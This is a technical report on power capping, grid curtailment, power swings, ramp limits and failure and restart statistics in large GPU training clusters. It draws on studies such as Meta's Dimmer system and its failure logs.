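Pipelines contain idle time even when all the GPUs are equally fast. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (2023) introduced Perseus, a system that slows the parts of a pipeline that would otherwise finish early, as well as computations that would otherwise wait for a straggler elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested Perseus on 16 GPUs with tensor and pipeline parallelism, and it reduced energy use by 7 percent without lengthening the 5.6-second step. Their own system, Kareus, also changes when exchanges overlap with computation. It used up to 28 percent less energy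 than Perseus in the same training time, though the real runs used models of at most about three billion parameters.

All these methods work best when the same GPUs or operations are ahead at every step, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Devraj and colleagues found that the straggler was nearly always the same GPU, which suits a fixed set of caps. But a later study from the same laboratory, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, found that the slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next across about 300,000 exchanges. It traced most of the waiting to small differences in how long identical matrix multiplications took. An operator can't adjust power caps quickly enough to follow a straggler that changes many times a second.

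The two findings may both be right, because they concern different intervals. A GPU that is always slightly slower falls further behind with every layer of a training step, but random variation can hide the difference within a single layer. Kurzynski and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a mixture-of-experts model whose GPUs synchronised in every layer. The leads were much smaller and harder to measure, but the same GPU was still usually the straggler, and adjusting the caps saved about as much power as in the dense model.

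Production clusters may have more waiting time to exploit, but some of it moves between GPUs. Lablup cites a study in which stragglers affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of GPU hours. The study attributed this more to uneven work than to faulty hardware. For example, some pipeline stages have less work than others, and their GPUs could run at lower clock speeds instead of waiting. Other delays occur when software pauses to free memory, and a fixed set of caps could not exploit these because they don't always start on the same GPU.

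Power savings that don't slow training are also a poor source of emergency cuts. A saving of 4 percent of the GPUs' rated power is far below the 25 percent cut that the utility requested in Phoenix, and at Meta's 16,384-GPU scale it amounts to less than half a megawatt. Operators have every reason to use such savings all the time, and once they do, any further cut that a utility requests will slow the run.

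## Observation of a working cluster: power capping on 83,000 GPUs

Meta uses power caps every day on about 83,000 GB200s at the 150-megawatt site that Ardestani and colleagues describe. The caps let Meta fit more GPUs into a fixed power supply and keep its circuit breakers from tripping. They are unrelated to the needs of the grid. Meta has published measured loads for the site, but most of its figures for training speed at different caps come from simulations run before the GPUs arrived.

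### A tree of power limits

Electricity reaches the GPUs through a tree of devices, each with its own power limit. A main switchboard, rated at about 3 megawatts, feeds smaller switchboards, which feed power panels, which feed the racks. A panel can carry up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for four GPU racks at the 49 kilowatts Meta allows for each. The limits of the smaller devices add up to more than the main switchboard can carry. This gives Meta more freedom in placing racks, but it must keep their total draw within the main switchboard's limit.

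On average, each main switchboard has about 160 kilowatts to spare, or roughly 100 watts per GPU, but 13 percent have less than 50 kilowatts. Meta can relieve those with the least spare power by moving support servers elsewhere, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying a lot of optical fibre. The imbalance leaves 5 to 10 percent of the power unused, because a large run can raise its GPUs' power only as far as the switchboard with the least spare power can support.

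Cooling draws power from the same switchboards as the GPUs. Meta planned for 300 kilowatts of cooling on each switchboard, but in summer cooling can briefly need more. The site therefore has the least power to spare for GPUs in hot weather, when the grid is often short of power too.

Meta's scheduler assigns GPUs according to the tree of network switches rather than the power distribution tree, so a large run spreads over many switchboards. If one switchboard overloads, only the GPUs below it can relieve it by drawing less power, but this slows the whole run.

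Suppose a main switchboard is 90 kilowatts, or 3 percent, over its limit. Each of its roughly 1,400 GPUs has to draw about 64 watts less. By Meta's figures, changing the GPU power limit by 60 watts near the site's usual setting changes training speed by 2 to 3 percent. Capping only those 1,400 GPUs would slow a run on all 83,000 by about that much and save 90 kilowatts. For nearly the same loss of speed, Meta could lower every GPU's limit by 60 watts and save 5 megawatts.

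A request from the grid is easier to meet in this respect, because the utility measures the load of the whole site and every GPU can contribute equally, whichever switchboard feeds it. A scheduler that considered both trees could help with local overloads. Ardestani and colleagues leave this as an open research problem, which is hard because the best job placement and the best power limits depend on each other.

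### Why the site already runs near 1,000 watts per GPU

A GB200's power limit can be set as high as 1,200 watts. Meta's simulations of large pre-training runs suggest that lowering the limit to 1,000 watts slows each GPU by only 5 percent, and that lowering it to 900 watts slows each by 12 percent.

Meta chose a setting near 1,000 watts because the site's power supply was fixed, while the number of GPUs was not. If $p$ is the limit per GPU, $f(p)$ its speed at that limit and $g(p)$ the power the site needs for each GPU, including its share of processors, fans and network, then the speed of the whole cluster is

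$$T(p)=N(p)\,f(p), \qquad N(p)=\frac{P_{\text{total}}}{g(p)}.$$

A lower power limit slows each GPU but leaves room for more of them. In the simulations, a cluster built for 1,000 watts per GPU was 9 percent faster overall than one built for 1,200. At 900 watts the gain was only 6 percent. Meta planned for 960 watts, which left room for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. Other constraints, such as the number of ports on the network switches, limited the final number to about 83,000.

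Once the GPUs were running, Meta found that it could raise the limit to 1,020 watts. The racks' power supplies had been overstating consumption. Sensors on the power panels gave more accurate totals, and the 70th percentile of the power supplies' readings in each minute matched these best. Judged by this corrected measure, the racks stayed within their budget at 1,020 watts. (A site that sells curtailment to a utility needs the same care, since a meter that reads high also misstates how much the site has saved.)

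| Change in the limit per GPU | GPU power saved | Speed lost | Power saved ÷ speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,000 W | 17% | 5% | 3.3 |
| 1,020 to 960 W | 6% | 2–3% | 2–3 |
| 1,000 to 900 W | 10% | 7% | 1.4 |

A site that ran its GPUs at 1,200 watts could offer a utility the saving in the first row, cutting its GPU power by a sixth and its speed by a twentieth. Meta has already used most of that saving to install more GPUs. It could still return to 960 watts with fairly little loss of speed, but below that each further watt saved would reduce speed much more.

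The ratio in the first row is far better than those Colangelo and colleagues measured on H200s, where the median was 1.27 for dense models and 1.43 for mixture-of-experts pre-training. This is mainly because their index averages over caps down to 200 watts, less than a third of the H200's rating, while Meta's projections stop at three quarters of the GB200's. On either chip, the first watts removed reduce performance least. Between 1,000 and 900 watts, Meta's ratio is already within the range measured in the laboratory.

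Another difference is that Colangelo and colleagues measured the power that the GPUs drew, whereas Meta's percentages refer to the power limit. A GPU that often draws less than 1,200 watts saves less than a sixth of its power when the limit drops to 1,000. Large runs probably also spend more of their time exchanging data than jobs on 8 to 32 GPUs do, and a cap barely slows the exchange. However, deep cuts could slow a GB200 more than an H200, because the GB200's memory also slows, losing 15 percent of its bandwidth between 1,000 and 800 watts.

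Even a moderate request to cut a whole site's power implies a deep cap on its GPUs. If Meta's site were drawing its full 150 megawatts, a 25 percent cut would be 37.5 megawatts. At 1,020 watts each, the GPUs account for about 85 megawatts of the total. If all the savings had to come from the GPUs, the limit on each would fall to about 570 watts, far below the range of Meta's projections. Cooling would also need less power, so the actual limit could be somewhat higher. But for a cut of this size, Meta might well lose less by stopping some jobs instead.

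### How Dimmer lowers the caps

A fixed power cap has to leave a margin for peak demand. To use some of that margin, Meta built Dimmer, a program that lowers the caps only when a power device is close to overload. Older systems often cut power sharply or evicted jobs, which can force a training run to restart.

Dimmer records the load on each device every second and averages it over seven seconds. It acts when the average approaches 97 percent of the device's limit. Averaging smooths out brief spikes that a circuit breaker would tolerate. A main switchboard can carry 20 percent more than its rating for about 45 seconds, and a panel can carry 10 percent more for 17 minutes. Readings usually reach Dimmer in about a second, though a few take over four. The servers apply new limits in less than a second, so even a slow response is fast enough.

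Dimmer then calculates how many watts it has to recover and goes through the jobs powered by the device in order of priority, which depends on job size. It caps small jobs before a large pre-training run. Within each priority group, Dimmer sets the same new power limit for every GPU, in steps of 10 watts and never below a fixed minimum. If capping the first group doesn't recover enough power, Dimmer continues with the next.

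The caps expire after a set time. Dimmer also sends each server a regular signal. If the signal stops, the server switches to a preset limit that is safe for the whole site, so a fault in the control software can't leave GPUs drawing more than the breakers allow.

The equal limits within a group are meant to protect synchronised jobs. Suppose a run on 10,000 GPUs, each limited to 1,000 watts, has to cut 100 kilowatts. If every GPU's limit drops by 10 watts, the run slows by at most about 0.7 percent, based on Meta's projected curve. If 1,000 GPUs drop by 100 watts each instead, they slow by about 7 percent, and the other 9,000 have to wait for them at every step. The waiting GPUs also draw less power, as Ardestani and colleagues describe, but that extra saving comes from lost work. An operator who accepts a 7 percent slowdown would do better to lower all 10,000 GPUs to 900 watts, which saves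 a megawatt.

Meta tested Dimmer on a single power panel. Engineers lowered the panel's limit in the software by 22 percent and, at the same time, started a power-intensive, high-priority job on some of its servers. Dimmer reduced the GPUs running lower-priority jobs to their minimum setting, and the average power of those servers fell by about 7 percent. The high-priority job ran for a minute, but the caps stayed on for another six minutes. The GPUs then returned to 1,020 watts.

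The 22 percent applies to the device's limit and the 7 percent to the load of some of its servers, so the test doesn't mean that Dimmer delivered a third of what Meta requested. The minimum setting determined the size of the cut, and an operator who needed a larger one could choose a lower minimum. The result is better evidence of speed, since Dimmer can lower power within seconds, while the utility in the Phoenix test allowed 15 minutes. But Meta's test is weak evidence of how a run on tens of thousands of GPUs would respond, because a panel supplies only a few racks and Meta was willing to slow down the jobs it capped.

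An operator could meet a grid request in much the same way, by entering lower limits for all the devices at once. Dimmer would need some changes first. Its priorities protect the largest run, which may use most of the site's power. Its timer can also release the caps while the utility's request is still in force. The load would then rise until Dimmer capped it again, whereas a utility usually wants a steady reduction. The preset limit that protects the breakers after a fault would also be too high if the operator had promised to use less power.

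### Power swings within a training step

Dimmer's seven-second average hides the much larger power swings within each training step. When all the GPUs pause together to exchange data, an H100's power draw falls by 80 percent almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths such drops.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a simple estimate of the effect on a whole site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle, and its power supply is about 90 percent efficient. Seen from the grid, each GPU's load therefore changes by

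$$\frac{700-100}{0.9}\approx 667 \text{ watts}.$$

The estimated power swing for 100,000 GPUs is 66.7 megawatts. By the same estimate, the 16,384 GPUs of Meta's Llama 3 run could have caused swings of up to 11 megawatts about every six seconds. Actual swings are smaller when a run exchanges data while it computes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has warned that demand from the largest data centres could drop by 300 megawatts in moments and return just as suddenly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

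The frequency of the power swings can matter as much as their size. Power systems have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings of a large training run were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Swings below 1 cycle per second can make distant parts of a grid oscillate against each other, while those from about 1 to 2.5 can disturb power plants that are close together. The shafts of large steam turbines respond to faster swings, from about 7 cycles per second, and prolonged resonance can damage them.

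In January 2019, an unstable generator in Florida caused oscillations of the first kind, of about 200 megawatts, which ended only when its operators took it out of service. They caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training load could drive stronger oscillations.

If a site has several runs, their swings may partly cancel. For $N$ similar runs with unrelated timing, the combined swing grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Sixteen runs that each swing by 5 megawatts would have a combined swing of about 20 megawatts, compared with 80 if they were in step. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, examines whether a shared power cap could bring them into step. In his model, a fast cap pushes the runs' peaks apart because it slows computation when total demand is high. The effect reverses if the cap's delay exceeds half a training step, which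 is three seconds for a six-second step. Dimmer's seven-second averaging alone takes longer than that, but it also removes most of a six-second swing from the signal, so Dimmer would hardly react to it. The model has not yet been tested against data from a real site.

### Dummy calculations, power floors and storage

Meta smooths these swings with a small program that constantly runs dummy calculations on every GPU. The calculations use only numbers already in the chip's registers, so they don't compete for memory, and they can raise a GB200's power to nearly 800 watts when training pauses. The program also times its own instructions. If they take longer than usual, the training job is probably using the same part of the chip, and the program cuts back the dummy work. On a cluster that filled the whole site, this eliminated the pulses from training and reduced training performance by less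 than 3 percent.

Meta had considered starting the dummy work only when power dropped. That would have required large changes to PyTorch, the software on which the training programs run, and the site's power readings came too slowly to trigger the work. Choukse and colleagues built a triggered version, called Firefly, which monitors each GPU about every millisecond. It slowed training by less than 5 percent but used many processor cores. It also tied the dummy work to the training program so closely that if the dummy work crashed, the training run could crash too.

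The GB200 has a built-in alternative that lets an operator set a minimum power level for each GPU and limit how fast its power rises or falls. When the work ends, the GPU stays at the minimum for a chosen time and then ramps down. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 percent of the GPU's rating, the highest setting allowed, and found that the run used 10.5 percent more energy. Power could still swing by at least 20 percent of the rating, because GPUs can briefly exceed it by about 10 percent. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt run to vary by only 10 megawatts, setting a minimum wouldn't be enough on its own.

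Energy storage wastes much less power. A battery or capacitor in each rack can charge while the GPUs exchange data and discharge while they compute. The *EasyRider* prototype spread an almost instant drop in power over 30 seconds or more. But storage large enough to cover the start or end of a run would be expensive and rarely used, so Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for starts and stops.

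Smoothing complicates curtailment. Dummy calculations use power that the operator is trying to save, but turning them off brings back the power swings. A 90 percent floor is also incompatible with a 70 percent cap, so the operator would have to lower both together.

### Stopping and restarting within ramp limits

Stopping a large run all at once is a hazard for the grid, even when the grid is short of power. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. If hundreds of megawatts of demand vanish, the grid's frequency rises, and generators may shut themselves off if it rises too far. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) notes that operators may have to shut down power plants to restore the balance, which may leave too little generation ready when the data centre comes back minutes or hours later.

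The largest known drops in load were unplanned. After a brief voltage disturbance, data centres can switch to their own batteries or generators, and many may do so at once. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that 3.8 gigawatts of load tripped offline in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. A training run that stops without warning has a similar but usually smaller effect on the grid.

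NERC had already issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on May 4. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it had seen load reductions and oscillations within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. These include finding out how fast each computing site might change its load, planning for sudden reductions and setting up direct communication with the site's operators. Companies had to report back, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions.

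Binding rules for data centres are coming. Proposed standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

Some grid companies already limit how quickly a large site may change its load. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) suggests a limit for California and lists those of other companies:

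| Grid company | Sustained change, megawatts per minute | Variation within about 5 seconds, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| California ISO (proposed) | 20 | to be decided |
| ERCOT, Texas | 20 | 10 (proposed) |
| Southern Company | 20 | 10 |
| ATC (changes above 50 megawatts) | 30 | 25 |
| AESO, Alberta | 10 | none listed |

The five-second limits apply to ordinary training as well as to stops. A run like Meta's Llama 3, with power swings of up to 11 megawatts, could break a 10-megawatt limit at every step unless its operator smoothed the swings. A run on 100,000 H100s could exceed all the limits several times over.

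The per-minute limits determine how quickly a large campus can shut down. At 20 megawatts per minute, Meta's 150-megawatt site would need seven and a half minutes to go from full load to zero. A one-gigawatt campus would need 50 minutes, or 100 in Alberta, while saving a checkpoint takes a minute or two. A partial cut is easier. The same campus could shed a quarter of its load in twelve and a half minutes, within the 15 that the Phoenix utility allowed. (California's proposed limit is an average over ten minutes. Read literally, it would permit an instant drop of 200 megawatts, which is one reason the state's grid operator is also working on limits for faster changes.)

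A gradual shutdown can waste a lot of energy if the operator ends the training jobs before reducing the load. If the one-gigawatt campus ended all its jobs at once and then ran dummy calculations to bring the load down over 50 minutes, it would use more than 400 megawatt-hours without training anything. The operator could avoid much of this waste by lowering the power caps in stages while the run continues, then saving the checkpoint and stopping only once the load is low.

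California's proposal applies the same limit to start-up and to restoration after an outage. A restarted run can take its GPUs from idle to nearly full power within seconds, so the operator has to start with low caps and raise them gradually, or start the jobs one after another. A three-hour stop on the one-gigawatt campus could therefore involve another 100 minutes of ramping, 50 before it and 50 after.

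An operator can plan these ramps when curtailing a run, but not when a job fails. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) includes job failures among the events that drop a cluster's power from peak to idle. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours.

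## Failure logs: how interruptions grow with the number of GPUs

Most of those interruptions came from hardware that failed without warning. An operator who curtails a run by removing machines also takes hardware away from it, so failure logs help show how a synchronised run responds. The logs cover months of work on tens of thousands of GPUs, far more than any controlled experiment.

Failures differ from curtailments in several ways. They happen without notice and on random machines, whereas an operator can save a checkpoint before a planned cut and choose complete replicas to shut down. Engineers usually replace a failed server with a spare, but doing so during a curtailment would save no power. Curtailed machines are also usable as soon as the power returns, without the days of repair that a failed machine may need.

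That last difference is smaller than it seems, because many failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies in which restarting on the same machines fixed some failures: 22.7 percent of them in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and 73 percent in a study on 256 GPUs. ByteDance's policy may explain part of the gap, because its software removes any machine with a clear fault and restarts on the same machines only when its tests find nothing wrong.

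### Why larger runs stop more often

Suppose that each server fails at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, independently of the others. One server then survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and all $N$ servers of a run survive with probability

$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^N = e^{-N\lambda t}.$$

The run as a whole fails at a rate of $N\lambda$, so the average time between interruptions is $1/(N\lambda)$, which halves when the number of servers doubles.

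*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked this rule against 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. Jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures. From that figure, the rule predicts an average of 8.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and the measured average was 7.9 hours. The trend held from 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. *CPR* (2020) had reported the same pattern for jobs that trained recommendation models.

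The rule does not predict $\lambda$, which varies widely. In the larger of the two clusters, the 30-day average moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug caused one peak, and bad InfiniBand links on a handful of servers caused another. Some rises came from new health checks, which exposed faults that had probably been there already.

Failures are also spread unevenly over the machines. During 224 training sessions over 73 days on Lablup's cluster of 63 servers, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Operators sometimes did this as a precaution, so not all of these cases were proven defects. Removing a few bad servers can therefore improve a run's reliability much more than making the run slightly smaller.

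### Interruption counts from six clusters

The largest job in these logs ran on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The causes they list add up to 678 interruptions, which implies that the job ran for about ten weeks. The Llama 3 run of 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. On smaller clusters, *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes 21 faults in three months on about 800 GPUs, and Lablup recorded 17 in 55 days on 504 B200s.

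| Cluster or run | GPUs | Period | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,000 | 11 months | 6.5 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,000 | 11 months | 2.3 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 | about 10 weeks | 2.3 |
| SAKURAONE | 800 | 3 months | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 days | 4.9 |

The last two rates and the one for Llama 3 are calculated from the counts, with eight GPUs per server. The highest rate is almost three times the lowest, but as the rule predicts, the rates don't rise with the number of GPUs. Small differences mean little, because the logs count different things. Lablup's total includes events such as slow performance, and SAKURAONE's includes faults that only threatened to disrupt work. Lablup's rate is also based on just 17 events, so the true rate could be anywhere between about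 3 and 8.

Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) links | 122 | 18.0% |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | 77 | 11.4% |
| Communication time-outs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
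| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Wrong numbers, including silent errors | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Meta attributes 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. That figure must include some ambiguous causes, such as kernel faults or time-outs, because the causes that are plainly hardware add up to only about 65 percent. Computation errors on GPUs were the top cause until Meta began to isolate faulty GPUs aggressively. Memory may have become more of a problem with newer chips. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, though they also had 2.4 times as much memory.

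ByteDance's log is larger but harder to compare. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts jobs. The paper's table lists about 55,400 incidents in three months, but they come from 778,135 jobs of all sizes, and we can't calculate a failure rate without the total running time. About 72 percent of the incidents were failures with a clear error message, and 11 percent were hangs, slowdowns or invalid numbers with no clear source.

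In the other 17 percent, or 9,582 incidents, developers deliberately stopped their own jobs to change the code or the data. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, partly for this reason. Planned stops are thus a normal part of training. A daily power cut would have raised the Llama 3 run's interruptions only from about eight a day to nine, although a cut lasts for hours and most restarts are much quicker.

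### One interruption every 51 minutes, or every 18

Salpekar and colleagues tested a layout of 12 replicas with 8,192 GPUs each, or 12,288 servers. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a run of that size would have 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. But the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. It describes the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Its full-size test can't resolve the difference because it was a single short run in which the engineers deliberately killed a replica.

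The 18-minute figure may come from the failure rate of Meta's older research cluster. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, 12,288 servers would have one failure every 18.0 minutes. The match may be a coincidence, and Meta doesn't say that it used this rate. If it did, the figure is an extrapolation from A100s and isn't evidence of whether failures grow faster than the number of GPUs.

If both figures are measurements, tripling the GPUs multiplied the interruptions by 8.5, so interruptions grew roughly with the square of the number of GPUs. A new cluster spread over several buildings could plausibly have more defects and more troublesome links at first. But interruptions did not grow this fast in the other logs. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job, the interruption rate per server fell by about 40 percent.

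Other estimates fall in between, but they depend on their assumptions. Lablup cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites another, of less than half an hour between failures from network links alone, if each link lasts five years on average. That lifespan looks pessimistic, because *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) quotes a failure rate from Alibaba of 0.057 percent of such links per month, at which 100,000 links would produce one failure every 13 hours.

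There is therefore good evidence that the failure rate grows in proportion to the number of GPUs up to about 32,000, but the rate at 100,000 remains uncertain by a factor of nearly three. The uncertainty matters because restarting a whole run of this size takes about ten minutes. The failure rate also affects how an operator might time a power cut. ByteDance holds back less urgent code changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so that the run restarts only once. An operator with 15 minutes' notice of a power cut could also try waiting for a failure. The chance that the run fails by itself within that time is 57 percent if failures come every 18 minutes on average, 25 percent if they come every 51 minutes, and only 8 percent at Llama 3's rate.

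### Links, storage and software

The failure surface of a run is the set of components and operations that can each stop the run on their own. It includes much more than the GPUs, which is one reason anyone planning to curtail some machines has to consider what else the run depends on.

Optical links are the most numerous of these parts. They can fail permanently, or they can "flap", meaning drop out briefly and recover. Borrill, who argues for a new network protocol, reproduces an industry projection of one permanent failure every four days and one flap every three hours in a cluster of 20,000 GPUs with more than 100,000 optical parts. Scaled to Meta's 32,000-GPU job, that would mean about 28 permanent failures and more than 900 flaps in ten weeks. Meta logged 36 interruptions from switches and cables and 61 from communication time-outs. If the projection is anywhere near right, most flaps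 don't stop a run. ByteRobust allows for this by tolerating a couple of network alerts within five minutes before it evicts a machine.

Storage failures can stop a run even when all its GPUs and links work. ByteDance's table includes 2,755 cases of full disks and more than 2,200 failures to reach a file system. A firmware bug blocked all writes to some of Meta's drives. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests on two to four, so small tests don't reveal every possible failure.

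Software faults can produce the same symptoms as broken hardware. In a month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced 62 illegal memory accesses. The developers' code caused 41, and the infrastructure caused the other 21.

### Silent errors and slow machines

Some faults don't stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong number and reports no error. The gradient exchange spreads the error to the weights of every replica. A restart may not remove it, because any checkpoint saved after the error contains it.

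*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one case every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions, more than twice the Llama 3 rate per server per day, though better detection could explain some of the increase. All 37 came from seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped above ten million. Engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

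The damage from such errors depends on where they occur. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects inside an H100 and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 small training runs. Training usually withstood rare errors, but errors in certain parts of the chip, or with certain number formats, could ruin a run even at moderate rates. The runs averaged about an hour and a half of computing time each, so they don't cover the effects of small errors accumulating for months.

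Machines often slow down without failing, and these slowdowns tend not to appear in failure logs. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a slow machine. Those jobs finished 35 percent later on average. ByteDance's table lists drops in training speed as only 0.8 percent of incidents, probably because it includes only those that the monitoring flagged. Lablup's operators had no record of the speed of individual steps, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions.

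The causes range from heat to worn optical links. Borrill describes how a link inside a server can drop to about a thirteenth of its normal speed without reporting an error. Ferrero and colleagues cite a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that hardware faults can last much longer. A power cap could make such faults harder to notice, because an operator who expects a slower run has less reason to look for a slow machine.

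### Why the faulty machine is hard to find

When one GPU stalls, the rest of its group stops, which stops the other groups that those GPUs belong to. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. By the time anyone looks, thousands of healthy GPUs show the same symptom as the broken one.

In one ByteDance case, a defective GPU halted all the others almost at once, and no machine reported an error. The job ended ten minutes later, when the communication library's time limit expired. Engineers had to run a test model on several machines for more than six hours to reproduce the fault. Ten minutes is a common limit, and *FailBench* (2026) describes the same wait in its tests. Wan and colleagues mention limits of 30 or 60 minutes.

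A time-out can mislead engineers about where the fault is. Kokolis and colleagues explain that a GPU may time out because another GPU never started the exchange, for example if it was still loading data. In that case, the GPU that reports the error and the network are both working properly.

Newer tools trace which GPUs are waiting for which others. Meta's tool first finds the exchanges that the whole job depends on, then the GPUs that failed to join them or made no progress. In a test with about 1,500 injected faults, on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Mycroft, which ByteDance uses in production, detected problems within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases but found the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in only 60 percent. Mycroft may have done less well because real faults are more varied than injected ones.

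ByteDance often removes suspect machines before it knows exactly which ones are faulty. Its ByteRobust system compares what the program is doing on each machine, finds the parallel group containing the machines that differ from the rest, and evicts the whole group. In one case it evicted six machines, and several days of testing then showed that two of them were defective.

For errors that leave no trace, ByteDance can replay the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay splits them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second splits them into six groups whose numbers are six apart, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. ByteDance needed this method for just over 1 percent of failures in its largest jobs.

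Curtailment avoids the search, since the operator knows which machines will be shut off. But if someone cuts power to a rack without signaling the training software, the remaining GPUs may wait for the full time limit before the run begins to recover.

### Whether curtailment causes failures of its own

Restarting a run carries some risk. *CPR* found that jobs were much more likely to fail near the start than later, probably because of user errors such as wrong settings. A run that resumes with the same settings should largely avoid those. Wan and colleagues also warn that the scheduler may assign machines in poor condition when a job restarts, so ByteRobust keeps a job on its current machines during planned code changes. An operator who releases the GPUs during a power cut can't count on getting the same machines back.

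Restarts can also fail repeatedly. At Meta, one 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their machines 548 times. Lablup's software made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 episodes, only four of which ended with the run working again. These attempts all followed failures, so some of the machines were probably still faulty. A restart after a planned stop should succeed more often.

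Switching GPUs off and on might also wear them out, because their parts expand and contract as the temperature changes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) argues that rapid changes in power and heat put stress on chips, solder joints and connectors, but gives no failure counts. It focuses on the swings within ordinary training, which occur about 14,000 times a day in a run with six-second steps. A daily shutdown adds only one more swing, though a larger one, because the whole server cools down. None of the logs discussed above compares failure rates before and after a planned shutdown, so they don't show whether this leads to failures. Rebooting a server seems fairly safe, since it fixed most of the faults at SAKURAONE within minutes, but a reboot is too short for the server to cool fully.

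The effect of power caps on failures is just as uncertain. Tyagi and colleagues note that some defects cause errors only at particular voltages, clock speeds or temperatures. A cap changes all three, so it could either trigger or prevent errors in a defective chip. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain why one of Meta's research clusters failed nearly three times as often as the other. If so, running GPUs less hard might reduce failures. But the two clusters differed in other ways, and neither study compared failure rates at different power caps.

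## Measured restarts at 100,000 GPUs, and runs built to lose a part

When an ordinary run loses a machine, all its GPUs have to stop and restart together. Salpekar and colleagues timed such restarts at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs and judged them too slow for a run of that size. Meta and Google have both built software that lets a run continue after losing a part. They built it to handle breakdowns, but an operator could in principle use it to shed load.

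### Where the ten minutes go

A restart begins with finding machines. If the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a new set, this takes up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby to replace the broken ones makes this step much faster.

The GPUs then have to reconnect. With Meta's own version of NCCL, this took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, so six times as many GPUs needed about twelve times as long. Si and colleagues report that Meta's version starts training up to 11 times faster than standard NCCL at 96,000 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues cite a case where ordinary software needed 1,000 seconds to connect only 2,048 GPUs.

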